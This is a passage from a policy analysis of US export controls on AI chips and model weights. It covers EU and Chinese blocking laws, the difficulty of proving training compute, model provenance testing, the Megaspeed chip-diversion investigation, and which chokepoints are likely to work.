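Adding US export controls to the annex of the EU's blocking statute might not change much. In 2018 the Commission added the sanctions that the US had just reimposed on Iran, but Total and other large companies left Iran anyway because losing the American market would have cost them more. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a case about a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that the statute's ban on complying with listed US laws applies even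 without an order from a US authority. But it also held that national courts must ask whether the penalty is proportionate to the company's likely losses. A company with much of its business in the US could therefore sometimes escape the consequences of complying with US law.

### Building alternatives

What governments spend is a better sign of their long-term intentions than what they say, although they have several reasons to spend money on AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. In October 2025 South Korea announced that its government and companies would obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Both announcements came before the June 2026 order, so neither programme can be a reaction to it.

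A country that builds a national model on American chips still depends on the United States, but for chips rather than models. If Washington cut off an American model, a Korean one would remain available, but BIS could still control the supply of chips for the next Korean model. Governments have also struggled to keep to their plans. Shamir reports that the EU scaled down the gigafactories and repeatedly delayed its planned law on cloud computing and AI. He compares European resources with the $125 billion Meta is investing this year, which exceeds Germany's defence budget and has still not produced a model equal to the best.

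Shamir suggests that Europe could instead gain influence by hosting data centres for American developers that are short of computing capacity. If the US government then restricted Europe's access, it would put its own companies' revenue and capacity at risk. This would make another order like the one in June more damaging to the US, but would not prevent one. The June order bound Anthropic because it is an American company, so Commerce could have sent the same letter if the servers had been in Sweden.

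### Mistral and the French company in case A

The French company Mistral shows what a US rule for weights would mean for an actual developer in an allied country. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, after training it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At the H200's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, the whole cluster performs

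3,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.9 × 10^17

operations a second. It would need about three and a half years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the 2025 rule. Even if Mistral had kept the model closed, the rule would almost certainly not have covered it.

To control a release like this one, BIS would have to lower the threshold, remove such models from its exclusion for published technology, and restore a direct product rule. Mistral would then need a US licence to publish French work from Paris. The EU's AI Act exempts most open-source models from some of the duties it places on other general-purpose models, partly to encourage such releases. This conflict would give the Commission a much stronger reason to use the Blocking Statute than any US rule has so far. Mistral would probably still hesitate to disobey Washington, because it has been building data centres with Nvidia chips.

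The French company in case A needs no US licence to sell its closed weights to the Brazilian customer. It probably needs no French licence either, unless the authorities tell it that the customer may use the model for weapons of mass destruction. If BIS restored the 2025 rule, the company would have to apply to BIS for a licence, even if the French government approved of the sale. France could seek an exemption by controlling large closed models itself. If it got one, the company would apply to the French government instead, which would decide whether to allow a sale that BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial.

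BIS might also ask the company for its training records to check the model's size. A 1968 French law forbids companies from giving foreign authorities commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. The company could therefore face a French penalty for answering directly or an American one for refusing.

Washington could try to avoid these conflicts by working through contracts. Nvidia might agree to sell chips only to customers who promise to follow US rules on the models they train. The European Community also objected to this kind of arrangement in 1982, arguing that a government that systematically encourages such clauses is using private agreements to escape the limits on its jurisdiction.

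### China's countermeasures

China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021. According to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*, they target foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese parties from ordinary business with parties in third countries. The Commerce Ministry issued the first order under the rules on 2 May 2026, after the US had sanctioned five Chinese refineries over Iranian oil. The order states that the sanctions "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*.

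The order binds people and companies in China, including foreign nationals and the local subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The ministry can fine those who disobey but may grant exemptions. Chinese parties can sue anyone whose compliance with the sanctions harms them.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 works mainly by retaliation. If foreigners help make or carry out discriminatory measures against China, the government can freeze their assets, refuse them visas, and forbid people in China to deal with them. The Commerce Ministry invoked the law in May 2025 in its reply to the US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, warning that anyone who carried out the American measures or helped to do so might be violating the law. On that reading, a Malaysian cloud provider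 that refused to use Ascend chips because of the guidance could face consequences in China.

In October 2025 China went further and copied the American technique of controlling trade between other countries. Under a new rule, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship goods between foreign countries if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The usual American threshold is 25% US content. The rule also covered certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology. China planned to review some applications case by case, including those for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

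China suspended its rare earth export rule in November 2025 as part of its trade truce with the US, before the part on foreign goods took effect. Writing the rule still weakened China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction. China would struggle to explain why US law shouldn't cover a Taiwanese chip made with American tools when its own rule would cover a German motor containing Chinese rare earths.

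The newest measure is State Council Order 835, which the government published on 13 April 2026. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* goes through it article by article. Officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by asking whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the country regulating it. This test is close to the genuine connection that international law requires. If they find that the measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The government can put foreigners who break this rule on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their property in China, and ban them from trading with or investing in the country. It can extend these penalties to companies they control.

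The Justice Ministry first used Order 835 on 15 May, applying it to an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. The case did not involve the US. Debevoise notes that Order 835, unlike the blocking order on the refineries, arguably applies to people outside China, though its practical effect abroad is unclear.

China has been more cautious about US controls on AI. In August 2026 it retaliated against several other American restrictions by listing six US entities and tightening controls on drone exports to the US. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling these measures "overall restrained". After BIS issued its November rule on rented computing, the Foreign Ministry complained of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*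 (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. China does not appear to have then issued a blocking order against the rule.

### Obeying two governments at once

Suppose China declared the November rule improper under Order 835. The Malaysian provider in case B would still need a US licence to keep renting 2,000 Nvidia chips to its Chinese customer. If it failed to get one and ended the rental, it would arguably be helping to carry out the US rule, and the customer could sue it in a Chinese court. If it continued the rental without one, BIS could refuse it more chips.

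The provider's response would depend on where it does business. It could ignore a Chinese judgment fairly safely if it had no property in China and no other customers there, but if it owned a data centre in Shenzhen, it could lose the data centre. The refinery sanctions suggest that many companies will still put US demands ahead of Chinese ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that international banks, insurers and shippers often drop a sanctioned company, even when American law does not bind them directly, because they fear losing access to the US financial system.

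An individual can face a sharper conflict. If the US Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, US law would forbid an American manager at a Shanghai cloud company from doing business with Moonshot. If China then issued a blocking order like the one for the refineries, Chinese law would forbid her from complying with the sanctions. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* advises companies in this position to consider asking China's Commerce Ministry for an exemption or the US Treasury for a licence. An employee could also resign, although a Chinese court might examine her reasons.

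### Dependence and its limits

Critics argue that wide US controls drive allies away. The European Community warned in 1982 that buyers would have "grave doubts" about the US as a reliable supplier. Chatham House attributes the growth of national AI programmes partly to American unpredictability. Defenders can answer that allies have complained for decades and kept buying from the US. European governments did not block the 2022 chip rules, and they responded to the June 2026 order with a mild statement and a request for talks.

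That record is good evidence that allies will comply in the short term, but it does not show that dependence is the only reason. In 1982 the allies thought Washington was wrong about the pipeline, but forty years later several shared its worries about advanced chips in China, and Dodge describes them as supporting the chip controls. The June order is a better test because it treated Europeans as a risk and they still did not retaliate. However, it lasted only eighteen days, and other models could do most of the same tasks.

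How easily an ally can leave also depends on what Washington restricts. Replacing its Nvidia chips would take a French developer years and a great deal of money, so the US can probably push chip controls quite far before the developer stops cooperating. The developer's customers can replace an American model much faster. Shamir observes that many businesses already choose cheaper Chinese models because they are good enough, and a company that has downloaded one no longer has to worry about an order from Washington to its supplier.

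## Where enforcement fails and where it works

To enforce a control on model weights, BIS would have to learn that someone had trained the model, prove how much compute and which chips they used, and identify who was responsible. It would then need leverage over that person and a way to stop others from making copies. Establishing the facts about training is the main difficulty when the weights are closed. If the weights are published, BIS can establish many of these facts but can do very little about the copies.

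| What BIS must do | Closed weights held abroad | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the model exists | Hard if only the developer uses it | Easy |
| Prove the compute and the chips | Needs the developer's or cloud provider's records | Anyone can count the parameters, but the rest still needs records |
| Identify who is responsible | Usually possible once BIS knows of the model | Easy for the developer, hard for people who pass on copies |
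| Reach that person | Depends on what the person owns in the US or needs from it | The same |
| Stop further copying | Possible while few people hold copies | Practically impossible |

### A transfer without paperwork

Someone who smuggles a server has to send it by air or sea and lie about it on a customs form, but US rules require no such form for an electronic transmission. If the French company in case A sends its Brazilian customer a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer takes a little over two hours and looks like an encrypted backup to a network operator. BIS would probably hear about it only from an employee, a customer, a cloud provider or an intelligence agency.

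BIS would not have to search for published models, because developers announce them, but a violation may have happened before the announcement. Under the 2025 rule, the Chinese company in case B would have needed a licence to move its closed weights from Malaysia to China, even if it planned to publish them a month later. To prove that the company had moved them before publication, BIS would need server logs from Malaysia or China.

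### Estimating compute and identifying chips

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters in Qwen3-8B from its published file, but the file's size doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, so outsiders rely on Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion. For a closed model, they often know neither number. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes compute estimates for hundreds of models, treats its most confident estimates as accurate to within a factor of about three and its most speculative to within a factor of about thirty.

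Information about the hardware helps, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an informant tells BIS that a developer ran 30,000 H100s for somewhere between 60 and 120 days, at 20% to 45% of their peak speed. The low and high estimates are

30,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.20 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

30,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.45 × (1.04 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

BIS could not tell from this evidence whether the model was above the 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the same evidence would clearly put it above Treasury's 10^25 threshold for banning an investment. An estimate is therefore more useful when the model is far from the threshold.

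Finished weights do not record which chips produced them. Some number formats run fastest on particular chips, so the format can be a hint, but a developer can convert the weights after training. Nobody can therefore examine K3 to confirm or refute the White House's claim that Moonshot trained on Nvidia GB300 servers. That would take invoices, data-centre logs or a witness. The best public evidence is often what developers volunteer. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, stated that the company had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A developer that expects a penalty for disclosing this information will probably stop doing so.

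The November 2026 rule on rented computing avoids most of these problems. It depends on which chips a data centre supplies and who the customer is, so BIS does not have to know what the customer trained.

### Showing that one model came from another

Researchers have made more progress in determining whether one model descends from another. This matters if a thief fine-tunes weights stolen from an American laboratory and presents the result as original work. It also matters to buyers that must avoid derivatives of Chinese models, as the Defense Department would have to under the Senate's draft defence bill.

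One test of whether a model was derived from another needs only the ability to prompt both. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the two models the same prompts and check whether they choose the same next token significantly more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the test flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the ones that worry BIS.

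An investigator who has both models' weights can be more certain. Training normally starts from random weights, and fine-tuning leaves clear traces of them. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can disguise a copied model by reordering its internal units, which changes the file but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a further test to withstand this. Both tests require the suspect model's weights, so they are of little use against a thief who doesn't release them.

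The original developer's records can fill that gap if querying the suspect model reveals enough about the probabilities it assigns to words. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that models memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If a suspect model's recall of the training texts follows the random order in which the original developer used them, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the probability of so strong a match by chance was about one in a hundred million or less.

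None of this settles an accusation of distillation, because a distilled model usually starts from its own random weights and learns only from the other model's answers. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) found that shared wording was an unreliable sign of which model had taught another, and that patterns of sentence structure were more informative. But two models may also resemble each other because both developers trained on the same websites, which now contain a lot of text by American models. The provider's account records are probably better evidence. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts, for example, concerns who collected the answers, although it cannot establish what they did with them.

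Proving that a model descends from an American one also does not create jurisdiction. If BIS showed that a Chinese company had fine-tuned a published American model, it would have shown only that the company started from a file that is not subject to the EAR.

### BIS's resources and its record on chips

BIS has few people to collect evidence abroad. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million, which Congress has since increased, and fewer than 600 staff to cover chips and everything else on the control list. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is very wide even though the chips carry serial numbers and need a building with a large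 power supply.

Still, investigators do catch chip smugglers, because smuggling leaves physical evidence. In December 2025, prosecutors announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Warehouse workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Investigators could find the warehouse, the labels and the chips, but copying a file leaves no comparable physical evidence.

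In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) reported charges, not convictions, against seventeen people in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The two departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration but do not explain the comparison. In 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion, so the departments were presumably not comparing total fines.

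### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed is a harder test because the company was a large customer that bought openly. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, writes that it rents out computing for training models and was one of Nvidia's biggest chip buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. The reported total is more than sixty times BIS's 2025 budget.

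According to the official account, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead on the investigation.

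What happened next is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* that the inquiry then stalled. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges were public by 1 December 2026.

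The Entity List rule that BIS filed on 23 November names three companies in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. It lists the same alias, 7Road International, for the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies. BIS had to name each company because it had suspended its rule on affiliates, so the listing would not cover a new sister company until BIS added it.

Because a risk of diversion was enough for the listing, BIS could act without a finished criminal case and while the facts were still in dispute. Alibaba, for instance, says that its subsidiary Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Bot Mutiny points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. But the listing came at least roughly two years after Commerce began its inquiry, and more than two years after if the inquiry opened before late November 2024. The listing restricts what the companies can buy from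 now on, so it would not affect the weights of a model that a customer had already trained on their chips.

### Reaching people in other countries

BIS also depended on Singapore, whose officers took part in the inspection. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore's own investigation continues. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he did not want companies to use his country to get around American export controls. In its November rule on rented computing, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export-control system.

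Threats of that kind should work fairly well in Malaysia, where the provider in case B wants more American chips and the government wants data centres. The laboratory in case D is even easier to investigate, because US courts can demand evidence from its American engineers and investor. The French company in case A would probably answer questions sent through the French authorities, as French law may require.

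The company in case C is the hardest to reach. Its chips, servers, staff and money are all in China, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce US controls. BIS could put the company on the Entity List, but it can already train models without Nvidia chips.

### No known penalty over weights

The US does not appear to have publicly penalized anyone for exporting model weights without a license. BIS says it never enforced the 2025 rule, and Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic ended in an agreement. The closest prosecution is probably that of a former Google engineer, whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The engineer took documents about Google's AI chips and computing systems, not model weights, and prosecutors did not need export-control law.

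This is weak evidence about how often weights leave the country illegally, since nobody was enforcing the one rule written for them. Even without that rule, an engineer would need a licence to send a Californian laboratory's closed weights to Z.ai today, because Z.ai is on the Entity List. A violation would also be comparatively easy to prove, since the laboratory's logs might show who copied the file, its training records could help to identify a model derived from the weights, and the engineer might still be in California.

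### Why copies persist

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that once people have copies of a model, they can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Each copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't stop someone from using it by closing an account or withholding an update. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on over a file-sharing network or on a hard drive.

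A website can block a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. But changing one of the eight billion numbers in Qwen3-8B produces a different hash and has no noticeable effect on the model's answers. People often quantize models for ordinary reasons, which also changes the hash.

Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Many are labeled with the model they started from, so a site could remove those quickly, but it would need provenance tests to find the rest. If a site screened a batch of uploads containing 1,000 hidden Qwen derivatives, and the test worked as well as it did for Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, it would find 800 to 900 of them, miss 100 to 200, and wrongly flag roughly 50 to 100 other models. The errors could be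 much worse if hidden derivatives were rarer than in the researchers' collection, or if uploaders were trying to defeat the test.

### What American hosts and clouds can still change

American repositories and cloud companies have no general duty to remove Chinese models, but their decisions still affect who uses those models. The effect depends heavily on the model's size.

Stored at four bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least eighteen of them just to load the model:

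1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

Few small companies own that much hardware. If American clouds stopped running K3, many of its American users would have to give it up or buy access abroad, even though they could still download the file for free. Qwen3-8B is only 4 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on an ordinary laptop, so its users need no cloud. Pressure on clouds is therefore most effective against the largest models, which are also the ones governments worry about most. It does little outside the United States, where other companies can serve the same file.

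Companies that run models for others can see accounts and patterns of use, which nobody else can see when a person runs a private copy. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) emphasises these companies' role in its case against current policy, and argues that the government should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. A cloud company can suspend a customer who is planning a cyberattack and leave the model available to everyone else. The customer may then move to private hardware, but that is expensive and slow for a model the size of K3.

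### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. If so, restricting copying after publication comes too late, and a useful control has to apply to something that is still scarce.

By that reasoning, a good chokepoint is something a developer needs repeatedly, cannot quickly replace, and gets from a supplier whom BIS can punish. Advanced chips fit this description best. Rented computing fits as long as most of it runs on American-designed chips. A public repository hardly fits. Access to American models falls between these last two. A developer that distils them needs many answers, and the provider can close its accounts, but the developer may be able to switch to another provider or to an open model.

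The Just Security essay argues that a strategy of chokepoints only suits a world with a single technological frontier. Despite the chip controls, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main American repository. This is good evidence that the controls have not stopped Chinese models from spreading, but much weaker evidence that they have not slowed Chinese developers, because downloads include small models that take little compute to train and nobody knows what the same companies would have released with unlimited chips. The essay accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment impose "meaningful costs and delays", and mainly questions whether delay will decide who leads in AI.

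Other critics point to the June 2026 order. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the eighteen-day shutdown of Fable and Mythos helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and made American models look unreliable. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

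The second point is convincing and supports Khawam. A business can replace one model with another in days, so access to a single model was a poor chokepoint. The first point needs more evidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order but must have trained it well before then. The order may have brought Z.ai customers, which is different from helping it build the model.

A more serious difficulty is that chokepoints become less effective over time. Each restriction on Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its own chips. BIS may be able to slow this by controlling chipmaking equipment, but it cannot count on American chips remaining as hard to replace as they are now.

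### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters reported in November 2026 on delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. If a chip shortage caused the delays, they would be some of the better evidence for Khawam's argument. But by then American companies were also trying to stop distillation, which should have different effects from a chip shortage.

A chip shortage slows the long first stage of training and leaves a developer with less capacity to serve customers, even if the developer has never used an American model's answers. Besides delaying releases, it would probably lead to higher prices, limits on use and perhaps smaller models. Losing access to American models' answers would mainly affect later training, when the developer teaches the model to reason and use tools. The first stage would finish largely on schedule, but the model would then take longer to release or do worse at reasoning and tool use.

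The new rule on rented computing could not yet have forced either company off chips it was lawfully renting, because there was still time to license existing rentals. A cautious provider might have refused to renew a contract, however. The older restrictions on selling chips to Chinese companies had applied throughout. The Entity List is an unlikely common cause, because Z.ai had been on it since January 2025 and Moonshot was not.

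Anthropic had announced its defences by mid-October, early enough to affect work in November. But it reported only how much reasoning text distillers could extract, not how much the defences weakened the distillers' own models. Chinese developers could also learn from other companies' models, including one another's published models.

A chip shortage is a more plausible cause of a lasting slowdown than lost access to American models, whose answers are easier to replace. A delay of a few weeks could come from either, or from ordinary engineering problems. The most useful comparison would be with a Chinese developer that was short of chips but had never relied on American models, or one that had plenty of chips but had just lost its Claude accounts.
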